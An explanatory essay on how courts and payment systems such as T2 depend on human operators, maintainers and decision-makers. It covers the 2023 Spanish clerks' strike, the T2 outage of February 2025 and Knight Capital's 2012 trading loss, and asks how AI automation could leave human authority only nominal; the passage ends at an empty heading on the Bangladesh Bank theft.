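# How courts, finance and information infrastructure depend on human operators and maintainers, and what automation changes

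## Operators, maintainers and the people who give direction

Courts, payment systems, computer networks and shared software depend on written rules, machines and people. Machines already do much of the routine work, while people operate and repair the systems and settle cases that the rules didn't anticipate. Automation, including automation that uses artificial intelligence (AI), can reduce the number of people an institution needs to keep working. Whether it also changes who can steer the institution is a separate question, because a court system could keep issuing judgments on time for years after everyone had lost the ability to change how it decides cases.

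Suppose a tenant moves out owing $3,000 in rent. The landlord sues and wins, the tenant does not pay, and the landlord asks the court to order the tenant's bank to hand over the money. A clerk checks the application against the judgment and sends it back if the names differ. A judge or court officer signs the order. At the bank, an employee who handles legal orders finds two customers with the same name and works out which one owes the debt. She also checks whether the balance includes money that the law protects from creditors, such as certain welfare benefits. Payment staff release the transfer, and if the receiving bank rejects it, they find out why. Engineers keep the court's filing system, the bank's ledger and the network between them running, and programmers, some of them unpaid, maintain free software that all these systems use. Legislators had already set the amount that creditors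 may not take.

The clerk and the bank employee are operators, people who run a system day to day and handle the cases it cannot process by itself. The engineers and programmers are maintainers, people who repair, update and adapt a system so that it keeps working. The legislators gave direction, which means choosing what an institution is for, which rules it follows and when those rules change. One person can do several of these jobs, and the distinctions between them are not always clear in practice. For example, a bank employee who decides that a doubtful deposit counts as a protected benefit comes close to making a rule for that account.

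### Being needed and having a say

An institution is functionally dependent on certain people if it stops or degrades when they stop working. Those people have leverage if they can influence the institution by withholding their work. Control requires more than dependence or leverage. People control an institution if they can find out what it does, decide that it should act differently and have that decision carried out.

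Operating an institution and controlling what it does can be separate roles. A bank's ledger may run on old code that only one technician still understands. The bank then depends on her completely, yet she has no say in whom it lends to or how it treats debtors. A justice minister, by contrast, may be able to halve the protected amount with a signature, though she could not process an order or restart a server. She has control if the clerks and banks apply the new figure.

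The technician's leverage is harder to judge than her importance. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) treated power as a property of the relation between two parties. The power of A over B equals B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba). That dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, allowing for the drawbacks of the alternative. So the technician loses most of her leverage when the bank signs a contract with an outside firm that knows the old code. The ledger needs as much attention as before, but someone else can now provide it.

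Emerson listed four ways a lopsided relation can move back towards balance. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger party provides, or find other sources for it. It can also give the stronger party status, so that the stronger party values the relation more, or join with others to cut off the stronger party's alternatives. An employer who automates a task is finding another source for the work, and workers who form a union are cutting off some of their employer's alternatives.

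In *Bureaucracy* (1922), Max Weber had already disputed the idea that being indispensable makes people powerful. If it did, he argued, slaves would have held power in every economy that ran on their labour. Emerson's scheme can answer this objection because dependence runs in both directions. Slave owners could not do without slave labour, but enslaved people who refused to work risked violence or death, so they had almost no way to use the owners' need. Leverage therefore requires both that others need the work and that workers can withhold it. The distinction between being needed and having leverage matters to a larger argument about AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them.

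People with formal power can also have little control. Weber described the political master, whether a monarch, a parliament or a whole electorate, as a dilettante facing an expert. Officials guard what they know, and a parliament that cannot find out what they are doing is therefore powerless. Frederick the Great of Prussia had the authority to abolish serfdom and issued angry decrees to do so, but by Weber's account his officials ignored them.

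Weber also held that a bureaucracy will work for anybody who gains control of it. An occupying army need only replace the top officials, and the rest carry on. One possible reason officials would serve an invader but ignore King Frederick is that the invader wanted taxes to keep coming in, while Frederick wanted his officials to do something new. Staff who keep an institution going through almost anything may also be very good at resisting changes to what it does. Weber gives each case only a few lines, so they are illustrations rather than strong evidence.

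### What repair contributes

Engineers have a simple way to calculate how much repair adds to a system. Adams (2016), in *Availability*, a NASA sheet of definitions, separates two properties that everyday speech runs together. Reliability is the probability that a system performs for a stated period with no failure at all. Availability is the probability that a repairable system is working at a given time, provided that people operate and maintain it as prescribed. Over a long period, availability comes to the share of time the system works:

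A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long the system runs on average before something breaks, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long people take on average to get it running again.

Suppose a system fails once every 1,000 hours of running, or about every six weeks. If each repair takes 2 hours, availability is 1,000 / 1,002, or 99.8%, which means about 17 hours of downtime a year. If each repair takes 200 hours, availability is 1,000 / 1,200, or 83.3%, and the system is down for about 61 days a year. The system breaks equally often while it runs in both cases, so the difference in downtime comes entirely from repair time.

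A repair can take 200 hours without being difficult. As the engineering association IEEE explains, the formula strictly describes inherent availability, which counts only the time people spend actively fixing a fault. Operational availability also includes scheduled maintenance and logistical and administrative delays, according to Adams. A technician may need two hours to replace a faulty part, while the bank needs eight days to find a technician or a manager with permission to let her into the building. The system's inherent availability is still 99.8%, but its operational availability is 83.3%. A shortage of people lowers availability mostly by lengthening these delays, which the equipment's specification sheet does not include.

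Maintainers also affect the other number in the formula, the time between failures, which they lengthen by replacing worn parts before they break. If neglect halves that time to 500 hours and each restoration takes 200 hours, availability drops to 71.4%.

With no repair at all, the first failure is also the last, and the useful figure becomes the chance that it has not happened yet. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute, gives the formula for a constant failure rate:

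R(t) = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the failure rate, 1/1,000 per hour, and t is the time in hours. Thirty days are 720 hours, so the chance of still working after 30 days is e^(−0.72), or about 49%. The chance falls to 12% after 90 days and to roughly one in 6,000 after a year.

A constant failure rate means that a system that has run for a year is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that started this morning. According to NIST, this suits the long middle stretch of a component's life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in. An abandoned system eventually leaves that stretch as its batteries age and its disks fill up, so over long periods the formula probably overstates its reliability. On the other hand, many important systems have spare components that take over automatically, so one fault does not stop them.

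The landlord's money passes through several systems in a row, which makes a failure more likely. If the systems are identical, fail independently and must all work at once, the chance that all of them are working is the chance that one is working, raised to the power of the number of systems (Adams, 2017, *Formulas*). Five systems at 99.8% each give 99.0%, and five at 83.3% give 40%. With no repair, the chance that all five are still running after 30 days is under 3%.

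None of these numbers measures direction. A bank system can have excellent availability while wrongly taking protected welfare money from every debtor.

### Why the work goes unnoticed

Accounts of how institutions work rarely mention repair, which is odd if it makes this much difference. Part of the explanation is what people mean by infrastructure. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) argued that something is infrastructure only in relation to what a particular person is trying to do. A cook uses the water supply to make dinner, while a plumber works on the same pipes as a job. They therefore asked when something is infrastructure, rather than what is. Several of the eight properties they listed help to hide infrastructure: it sits inside other structures, its users do not have to assemble it afresh for each task, and members of a group learn to take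 it for granted as they join. The last property is that it "becomes visible upon breakdown", such as when the server is down or the bridge washes out.

A digital library and publishing tool was built for about 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny worm. Over three years, researchers interviewed and observed more than 100 of them at 25 laboratories. Most of those they asked liked the software but had not signed on to it. Resources and computing skills varied widely, and most of the laboratories relied on one "computer person", often a student. Even a satisfactory program was not yet infrastructure for a biologist who had nobody to get it running.

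Graham and Thrift (2007), in *Out of Order*, called repair and maintenance a "missing link" in social theory and blamed the very idea of infrastructure for pushing the work out of researchers' sight. Jackson, in *Rethinking Repair*, traced the neglect to a habit of focusing on inventions when they are new. He noted that pictures of great ships show them at their launch or in their prime, and hardly ever on the beaches of Bangladesh and India where, by some estimates, workers eventually take apart 80% of the world's commercial fleet. He proposed assuming instead that things are always breaking, and asking who keeps them going. He also connected visibility with reward, noting that on an American campus everybody sees the professors, few people see the night cleaners, and their pay differs accordingly.

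These arguments are about where scholars should look, and they do not measure how much work goes unseen. Some numbers exist for open source software, which anyone may read, use and modify. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) surveyed 142 developers, who reported that about two in three of their tasks were more likely to be invisible than visible and that half of their work was unpaid. The two-in-three figure depends partly on how the question was framed, because developers prompted to think about visibility rated their work as more visible than those prompted to think about invisibility. Lange, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Labor*, interviewed 19 contributors and described how GitHub, the website where many projects keep their code, records changes to the code but not the time people spend calming disputes or teaching newcomers. The sample is small and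 comes from projects with grants, but the gap in the records does not depend on the sample. A manager who uses such records to decide which staff to cut will undercount the work they do.

Mark Thomas Young, in *Now You See It (Now You Don't)*, disputes how much a breakdown can teach people about the systems they rely on, with good reason. An outage shows everyone that they relied on the part that failed, but it does not show them all the faults that maintainers caught in the same month. The system was also never invisible to its maintainers.

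### Absent, or present without deciding

An institution can lose the contribution of its people when they are absent because of a strike, an epidemic, dismissals or the automation of their jobs. It can also lose that contribution when they keep their jobs, titles and passwords but someone or something else makes the decisions.

When people are absent, how well the systems function depends on how long they can run unattended, which faults stop them, and who could step in. The availability formula gives a rough first answer. Without the employee who told the two customers apart, the bank either leaves the landlord's order in a queue or takes money from the wrong person.

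When people are present without deciding, availability may not fall, and may even rise. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes a precedent from Ming China, where officials called Grand Secretaries drafted responses for the emperor. Only he could approve a draft or write a different one. But approving a fluent, properly formatted draft that cited the correct precedents took far less effort than rejecting it, so the draft became the default. The paper predicts that AI will strengthen this effect, because properly checking a machine's legal brief means redoing much of the work. A person in that position holds nominal authority, a formal right to decide that no longer changes what happens, and usually still takes the blame. In the landlord's case, the bank employee would still see a screen that names the debtor and proposes the transfer, with several hundred more orders waiting. She could click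 "reject", but to know whether she should, she would have to look up both customers herself.

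## How courts turn a filing into an enforced judgment

Many people handled the landlord's order before it reached the bank, and most of them could have stopped the claim by doing nothing. Procedure varies by country and by American state, but a $3,000 rent claim usually goes through much the same steps in American courts.

### A claim for unpaid rent

The landlord files a written complaint and pays a fee. The case begins only when a court clerk accepts the papers. The clerk then gives the case a number and issues a summons, a document that orders the tenant to respond. The law sets a time limit on claims, so a landlord who cannot file before it expires loses the right to sue.

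Someone, usually a sheriff's deputy or a private process server, then has to serve the tenant by delivering the summons and complaint. The server signs a statement of when and how the tenant got the papers. A court generally has no power over a person who has had no proper notice of the case. If nobody serves the tenant, the claim goes no further, and if the server lies about the delivery, the tenant can later ask a judge to cancel the judgment.

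Next, a clerk or judge sets a date for the hearing, which English courts call listing. An unlisted case remains open but does not progress, and a listed case still needs a judge who is free on the day. In Vigo, in north-western Spain, a justice workers' union warned in November 2026 that one unfilled post for a relief judge would force the courts to suspend 143 trials, according to El Español's *Denuncian que la falta de un juez de refuerzo en Vigo provocará* (2026). Some of those cases dated from 2021, and the courts had already postponed them twice. LegalToday's *Juicios señalados hasta 2030 y graves retrasos en las ejecuciones* (2026) reported that Madrid's labour courts were scheduling some hearings for as late as 2030.

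At the hearing, a judge listens to both sides and decides. If the tenant never responds, the landlord can win by default, and when the claim is for a fixed sum of money, many courts let a clerk enter that judgment without anyone weighing the evidence. The claim therefore moves faster when the tenant doesn't respond, but it still stops if no clerk is there to process it.

The clerk records the judgment in the court's register. That entry normally starts the period for filing an appeal, and other officials check it before they act. The landlord then has to apply for an enforcement order, because the court does not collect the money itself. A sheriff or process server delivers the order to the tenant's bank. If the landlord never applies, the judgment goes unenforced and lapses after some years.

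### A prosecution for bank robbery

Criminal cases have stricter deadlines, and missing them can free the defendant. Suppose FBI agents in the United States arrest a man for robbing a bank, a federal crime. They must bring him before a judge without unnecessary delay. Prosecutors then have 30 days to obtain an indictment, a formal charge from a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, at least 12 of whom must agree. The trial must start within 70 days of the indictment or of his first appearance in that court, whichever is later. Many kinds of delay don't count toward the 70 days, but if the time runs out and the defendant asks, the judge must dismiss the charges.

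The man knows about the case because he is in custody, so service matters mainly for witnesses. A marshal or another adult with no part in the case hands them a subpoena, an order to appear. At the trial, 12 jurors must reach a unanimous verdict while a court reporter or a recording system keeps the record. If a large part of that record goes missing, an appeal court may order a new trial. The judge pronounces the sentence with the defendant present and signs the judgment, and the clerk enters it. Deputy marshals then take him to a prison the federal Bureau of Prisons has chosen. If the deputies did not move him, he would stay in a local jail, or at home if he was on bail.

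The judge, clerk and court reporter in this case work for the courts. The FBI agents, prosecutors, marshals and prison staff work for the Department of Justice, which is part of the executive branch. This division causes little trouble in an ordinary prosecution, since the department's officials want the sentence carried out as much as the judge does.

### Why enforcement is the weak point

A court's own staff can take most cases as far as a judgment, but the court relies on people it does not employ to enforce the judgment. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* No. 78 (1788) that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and needs the executive's help even to make its judgments effective.

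Routine enforcement works because the people who carry it out have no stake in the dispute. The tenant's bank has no reason to favor either side, and it may have to pay the debt itself if it ignores the order. Sheriffs, whom voters elect in most American states, rarely have a reason to protect a particular tenant. In England, county court bailiffs work for an agency of the Ministry of Justice, which also has no stake in most rent disputes. Enforcement becomes difficult when a court rules against the officials who would have to enforce the ruling, or against their superiors.

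The US Marshals Service protects federal judges, moves prisoners and carries out court orders. Congress created the office of marshal in 1789, in the same act that set up the first federal judicial districts. According to the Department of Justice's *Organization, Mission and Functions Manual*, the attorney general began supervising the marshals in 1861, and they have been under the department since its creation in 1870. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes them as accountable to both the executive and the judiciary. The service is a bureau under the attorney general's "authority and direction", but federal law also requires it to carry out lawful court orders.

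A deputy whose superiors told her to ignore a judge would therefore know what the law required, but those superiors assign her work and decide on her promotion. When the *Just Security* article appeared, no court had yet faced marshals who stood down on the administration's orders.

Courts would have some options. In *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive*, Noll (2025) disputes the common assumption that courts depend entirely on the executive, pointing to sanctions that do not involve custody and to deputies whom judges appoint themselves. *Just Security* treats using other officials in place of the marshals as an extraordinary step, to be taken only after other measures have failed. Fines on individual officials look more practical than appointing deputies, because a private bank can pay a fine from an official's account without a marshal's help. A judge could appoint a deputy in an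 afternoon, but the executive runs all the federal jails. The people who do the executive's work can still refuse an unlawful instruction, which is one reason automating that work matters to courts.

In May 2025 Democrats in Congress proposed a bill to move the Marshals Service into the judiciary, Michigan Public's *Democrats seek to insulate security for judges from executive branch politics* (2025) reported. The chief justice and an administrative board would appoint its director and the marshals, according to Courthouse News. The Justice Department's manual, signed that September, still placed the service under the attorney general. The bill would remove the marshals' conflict of loyalties but leave prisons and prosecutors in the executive branch. It would also give judges their own armed force, weakening a separation between judging and force that also protects people from judges.

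### The Spanish clerks' strike of 2023

Enforcement can also fail inside the courthouse. Spain's *letrados de la Administración de Justicia* are legally trained senior clerks who run the court offices and answer to the Ministry of Justice. They numbered about 4,300 in early 2023, according to *Carta al presidente del gobierno* (2023), a letter to the prime minister about their dispute. By law, only they could release money from the courts' deposit account, which held €4.5 billion on average, including maintenance payments, compensation for injured people, fines and auction proceeds.

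The clerks went on strike on 24 January 2023 and signed an agreement nine weeks later, on 28 March, according to the European Commission's *2023 Rule of Law Report*. A 2009 law had transferred work to them from judges, and they complained that their pay had not risen to match. Williamson reported in *Chaos in the Spanish justice system due to the strike of lawyers* that they wanted 85% of a judge's salary.

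Trials in Girona stopped on the first day of the public administration lawyers' strike, and Catalan News' *Trials in Girona suspended as public administration lawyers go on strike* (2023) described empty courthouse corridors. According to Williamson, the strike had cancelled 146,000 hearings and lawsuits after a little over three weeks. El Cronista's *Huelga de letrados en Madrid* reports that Spain's judicial council calculated that the strike had held up about €1,286 million in payments, including €295 million in Madrid. The strikers had estimated about half that total.

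By the end, the strike had suspended more than 350,000 trials and hearings, according to the *Informe de las actividades de los órganos de gobierno* (2024), the annual report of Spain's bar council, the Consejo General de la Abogacía. The organisers counted 400,000 cases cancelled, suspended or delayed, a broader category, and €1.28 billion in frozen money, according to the claims company reclamador.es (2023). Their €1.28 billion is almost exactly the judicial council's figure from February, so it probably understates the final amount. Notin's *El Consejo de Ministros ha aprobado la subida salarial de jueces* put the frozen money at €1.5 billion.

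The strikers claimed that 73% to 85% of clerks took part, while the ministry counted between 18.9% and 33.9%. According to Williamson, part of the gap arose because the strikers included colleagues on leave.

Judges, prosecutors and most other court staff kept working throughout, but they could not fill in because the law reserved the clerks' powers to clerks. In Emerson's terms, the courts had no other source for what the clerks provided. Unlike a bank, which can hire an outside firm that understands its old code, a court cannot lawfully have a contractor release money in a clerk's place.

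The clerks' leverage won them a raise of €430 to €450 a month (Ministerio de Justicia, 2023). Crónica Económica put the cost of the deal at about €22.7 million, which matches paying 4,300 clerks an extra €440 a month for a year. By mid-February, the strike had held up payments worth more than 50 times that amount. The agreement also promised to encourage the clerks to take part in carrying out the ministry's modernisation projects, but it gave them no power to choose the reforms.

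Other court employees, a larger group, achieved less by striking. On 17 April, 45,000 of them began stopping work from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. every day, according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *Justice officials begin an indefinite strike with partial stoppages* (2023). They asked for a similar rise, which would have cost about €200 million. Noudiari reported that they suspended the strike after more than two months because of a coming election, without achieving their aims. Unions later settled for €165 to €250 a month. The election and the shorter stoppages make the comparison imperfect, but the clerks' demand was much cheaper to meet, which suggests that leverage depends on the cost of meeting a demand as well as on the damage a strike does.

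When the clerks returned to work, lawyers faced a surge of delayed notifications, many of which start deadlines, so the ministry capped the number that each court could send. Gumpert Melgosa (2023) explained in *White Smoke* that a court could exceed its average volume by no more than 50%. A court that had sent nothing for nine weeks would therefore need at least 18 weeks to catch up.

The effect on the length of cases is harder to isolate. The Council of Europe, an international human rights organisation, publishes two measures of how well courts keep up with their caseloads. Disposition time is the number of days courts would need to resolve their pending cases at their current pace. The clearance rate is the number of cases they resolve for every 100 they receive. The figures below cover disputed civil and commercial cases in Spain's courts of first instance. They come from the organisation's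 commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ, 2023) and from later Council of Europe country profiles.

| Year | Disposition time | Clearance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 359 days | 97.9% |
| 2023 | 444 days | 84.1% |
| 2024 | 423 days | 81.5% |

Disposition time rose by 85 days in the year of the strikes. But the clearance rate fell further in 2024, when the clerks were back at work, so the strikes cannot be the whole explanation. The Council of Europe counted 11 judges per 100,000 inhabitants in Spain in 2024, less than half the EU median, and 103 other court staff, well above the median of 59. A Spanish judge therefore relies on about nine other people, some of whom hold powers that the judge does not.

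### AI in courts in 2026

Much of the work behind these delays is reading, sorting and scheduling, which AI can do. England and Wales have announced some of the most specific plans to use it for this. More than 80,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, according to Police Professional's *AI to play bigger role in efforts to tackle court delays* (2026).

In February 2026 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, promised a trial of J-AI, an assistant to help judges list cases for hearing. He also promised more AI transcription of hearings and pilots for judges and legal advisers in magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crimes (Computer Weekly, *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI*). In June the government added AI legal assistants for the Crown Court. Officials described them as digital paralegals that would summarise documents,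 research precedents and manage case files (Scottish Legal News, 2026, *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*). The Ministry of Justice said AI would play no role in judicial decisions. Andrew Thomas of the Criminal Bar Association wanted clear guidance, and tools that help judges and lawyers without replacing them.

The technology for these assistants was "yet to be developed", according to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026), and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked for a thorough evaluation of the pilot. The announcement therefore shows what ministers intend, and the hours they hope to save are a forecast.

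Ho and Martin argued that judges in the United States have only unsatisfactory AI tools to choose from. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) proposed a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, for testing the most advanced models. It matters who controls such a system for the same reason it matters who supervises the marshals, because judges who rely on software that a ministry or company can alter depend on one more outside party.

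Employment tribunals in Great Britain, which hear disputes over matters such as dismissal and unpaid wages, received about 14,000 single claims between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier. They resolved about 6,100, and about 70,000 remained open, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). At that pace, clearing the open claims would take almost three years even if no new ones arrived.

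Judge Barry Clarke, who heads the tribunals in England and Wales, said that judges saw AI as a possible factor in more complex claims, but he called this view anecdotal and saw no obvious explanation for the increase. Judge Susan Walker, his counterpart in Scotland, reported a high volume of correspondence, mostly from people without lawyers, who often used AI. The official statistics do not measure AI's contribution.

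Tribunals resolved 12% fewer single claims in the 2025–26 financial year than in the year before, while new claims rose by 39%. The rise in new claims alone would not explain why tribunals resolved fewer. Longer AI-written submissions might have slowed them down, but so might a shortage of judges. The Work Rights Centre, a charity, noted that judicial capacity had not kept up with caseloads. Guidance in force since June allows tribunals to limit the documents they consider in applications for interim relief, because AI-written submissions in these applications are often too long or unfocused.

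### Tasks that software can do and acts that need a person

An AI system can summarise a file, draft a judgment or propose a date, and a judge can use or discard the result. It could also produce a flawless summons in the landlord's case, but if the rules require a clerk to issue it and no clerk did, the tenant could challenge everything that followed. A prison sentence that no judge imposed could also be challenged, however good the draft. Spanish court staff warned during their own dispute that proceedings are void without the judge or clerk whom the law requires, Crónica Económica reported.

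Listing, or choosing hearing dates, is harder to classify as clerical or judicial work, because whoever chooses the dates decides which victims and defendants wait longest. English courts treat it as a judge's responsibility, so J-AI is supposed to assist judges with it.

These legal requirements last only as long as legislators keep them. The Spanish parliament moved powers from judges to clerks in 2009, and another parliament could move some of them to software, which would also remove the leverage the clerks used in 2023. Even if the law still requires a signature, the signer's influence can shrink. *Agentic AI could become "default doorway" into justice system* (Hilborne, 2026) describes an October 2026 Law Society report that raises this possibility. According to the report, AI that chooses the authorities and ranks the arguments could influence what a judge regards as a reasonable decision.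 The report drew on interviews with 30 people and found that agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, was not yet in use in the justice system, so its warnings are predictions.

### Whether AI should decide small claims

Small claims are the usual candidate for further automation, because the sums are low and the delays are long relative to them. Someone whose employer owes them a month's wages may gain more from a fairly good decision next week than from an excellent one in three years. When a tenant does not respond to a claim, a clerk may currently enter judgment without examining the lease, so software that read it would add scrutiny.

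The objection that AI isn't capable enough is getting weaker. In July 2025 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's AI model, the briefs from a case he had argued before the US Supreme Court. He had it answer the questions the justices had actually asked, and concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate before the Court. Ho and Martin noted that it sometimes missed the point of a question. Models have improved a great deal since then, but arguing one side well is a different skill from deciding which witness to believe.

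Private arbitration has already automated part of the decision. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The software drafts the decision, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. The parties choose this procedure, but a tenant sued by her landlord has no choice about the court. Both sides in a construction dispute are also usually businesses with written contracts, whereas a tenant's defense may depend on her word that she paid in cash.

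The more serious objections concern mistakes and control. A flaw in a shared system could affect every similar claim in the country, while a careless judge affects only the cases in one courtroom. Appeals would catch only some of these errors, because few people who lose $300 will spend a day and pay a fee to contest the decision. Whoever maintains the system could use a single update to change how it treats thousands of tenants, and a government that runs the system may also be their landlord.

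The case for AI is therefore strongest for undisputed claims over fixed sums, provided the losing side can get a free hearing before a judge. It is much weaker where the court must decide whom to believe. Since appeals would miss many errors, judges would also need to rehear a random sample of the AI's decisions, including ones nobody had contested.

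## How payments are settled and repaired

The court order against the tenant led to a transfer between two banks. Banks usually send small transfers like this one in batches and later settle the totals they owe each other. Large or urgent payments go through the central bank one at a time, and mistakes there are expensive and hard to undo.

### From instruction to settlement

Suppose a German carmaker owes €20 million to a parts supplier in France. One employee in its finance department enters the payment and another approves it. The carmaker's bank checks that both employees were authorised, that the account holds enough money and that the supplier is not on a sanctions list. Software makes most of these checks. If the supplier's name resembles one on the list, or if its account number changed last week, a bank employee may hold the payment and phone the carmaker.

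Next, the German bank sends a payment message over a secure network. Many banks use Swift, a cooperative owned by its member banks. The network confirms which bank sent the message and delivers it, but the central bank moves the money by subtracting €20 million from the German bank's account and adding it to the French bank's.

T2 settles payments in the euro area. The European Central Bank (ECB) runs it with the central banks of Germany, France, Italy and Spain. According to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026), T2 settled 431,067 euro payments on an average day in 2025, worth €1.93 trillion. At that rate, it settles the equivalent of the euro area's annual output in about eight working days. Half of the payments were for less than €6,770, partly because customers also use T2 for small, urgent transfers.

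If the German bank has enough money in its account, T2 settles the payment at once, usually in under a minute. If not, the payment joins a queue, where urgent payments go first. Once the payment settles, the French bank credits the supplier. Afterwards both banks reconcile their accounts by comparing their own records with the central bank's and explaining every difference. Someone has to find out whether a payment that appears in only one set of records is a duplicate, a typing error or a theft.

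Once T2 has moved the money, settlement is final. The German bank cannot take the €20 million back, and if it goes bankrupt that afternoon, EU law stops its liquidator from reversing the transfer. The French bank can therefore use the money a minute later to pay a third bank, which can use it to pay a fourth. If the first payment were reversible, the later ones would be in doubt, and a careful bank would wait before passing the money on.

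Finality determines which bank has the money, not who is entitled to it. If the carmaker's employee typed an extra zero, the supplier owes the carmaker €180 million. The carmaker has to ask for a new payment in the other direction, and sue if the supplier refuses. A check before settlement is therefore much more useful than the same check an hour later.

### Where people still act

Very few payments fail. T2 rejects payments that have not settled by the end of the day, and the monthly average ranged from four a day in August 2025 to 74 a day in February. But the unsettled payments in August were worth an average of €39.5 billion a day, because problems at the banks affected a few very large payments. In *Update on T2 operations*, Debeaumont (2025) attributed such spikes mainly to banks making overnight deposits by mistake. Operations staff therefore handle few such cases, though each can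 involve billions of euros.

Treasury staff also step in when their bank runs short of money during the day. They have to decide which payments can wait, and other banks may be counting on those payments. A bank can pay from its balance, from incoming payments or from intraday credit, an interest-free overdraft that it must back with collateral and repay by the evening. This credit covered less than 2% of the value settled in 2025 because banks held plenty of reserves.

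Longer opening hours make this harder to staff. T2 is open for 22.5 hours each weekday, while TIPS, the ECB's system for instant payments, never closes. A bank can therefore run low in TIPS on a Sunday morning, when it cannot top up from T2. Banks that the ECB consulted in 2025 wanted longer hours in stages and named extra staff among the costs. The ECB responded by planning a weekend window of one or two hours in T2. It also planned a function, due in June 2026, that moves money automatically when a bank's TIPS balance crosses a set minimum or maximum. Together, these changes would let banks rebalance over the weekend without hiring extra staff to do it.

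Crisis managers at the ECB and the national central banks decide whether to halt or delay the whole system. They can extend T2's 18:00 deadline for payments between banks, and did so six times in 2025. A later deadline helps only if the banks can keep their own systems running. *Market consultation on the effectiveness of cut-off delays* (Körner, 2026) reports that more than half of the 107 institutions that answered an ECB survey could keep them running until at least 22:00. People who can hold back payments can also influence who gets paid, which was at issue in the 2025 dispute over US Treasury payments.

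### The T2 outage of February 2025

On 27 February 2025, T2S, the ECB's platform for settling securities trades, began to fail at 08:07. T2, its platform for large payments, followed at 10:15, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. A storage component had broken, and the mechanism that should have taken over from it failed at the same moment, which the vendor had never seen happen before.

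Staff could see that T2 had stopped settling payments, but they misjudged the cause. They suspected a database error that switching to the backup site would have copied, so they searched the transactions for it while the system was offline. TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025), a Reuters reconstruction based on interviews with a dozen people, reports that crisis managers opened an emergency channel for critical payments at 11:30. Banks had to submit every payment manually, and only a few dozen went through, on a day when T2 would normally have settled more than 400,000.

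In the afternoon staff found the broken component. They started switching to the backup site shortly before 16:00 and finished at 17:15, and settlement resumed at 18:00. T2 had been down for almost eight hours and T2S for almost ten. The ECB's annual report reverses these figures, which doesn't fit when the two systems failed.

Central bank staff worked into the early morning to clear the backlog. Even so, more than 15,000 people in Greece, most of them elderly and poor, received their welfare payments late, and many people in Austria received their salaries and pensions late. Many more people were due to be paid the next day, the end of the month.

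Staff spent most of the February outage diagnosing the fault. Once they decided to switch sites, moving and restarting the system took about two hours. On 5 May another hardware fault stopped T2 at 12:36. Staff switched to backup equipment in the same region, and the system was working again by 14:29, according to Debeaumont. With the right diagnosis in February, they could probably have restored T2 soon after noon. Their caution was sensible given what they believed, but it left the spare equipment unused for hours while they worked out whether it was safe to use.

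T2's availability for 2025 was still 99.8%, above its target of 99.7%. The remaining 0.2% is about eight of the hours that the ECB counts. The annual average doesn't show whether those hours fell on a quiet day or on payday.

The ECB drew up 20 improvements after the outage and scheduled a live trial of the emergency channel for March 2026, which the most important banks would have to join. Maintenance has since caused other problems. On 24 November 2025, T2 slowed badly because programmers had reformatted a log to make it easier to read, and the new formatting used too much processing capacity. Körner (2026) reported in *Operational matters* that staff stopped the process at 20:05, restarted T2's scheduler at 20:50 and removed the new feature the following night. Another software update caused short outages on 29 June and 6 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers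 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A system that keeps running after a fault can do more damage than one that stops, as T2 did. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of its own software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened.

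Knight's order router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. The code used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

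In July 2012 Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter, so it kept sending orders.

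The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

Knight's staff had some warning. Beginning at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not show the limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not block orders.

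The technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so incoming orders triggered Power Peg on those servers as well.

The people who could have disconnected the router did not need to understand the fault first, but they were busy looking for its cause, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. Knight's managers had complete authority over the router, yet for 45 minutes they failed to find out what it was doing or stop it. The losses were permanent, and within a year Knight's parent company had merged with a competitor.

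### The Bangladesh Bank theft

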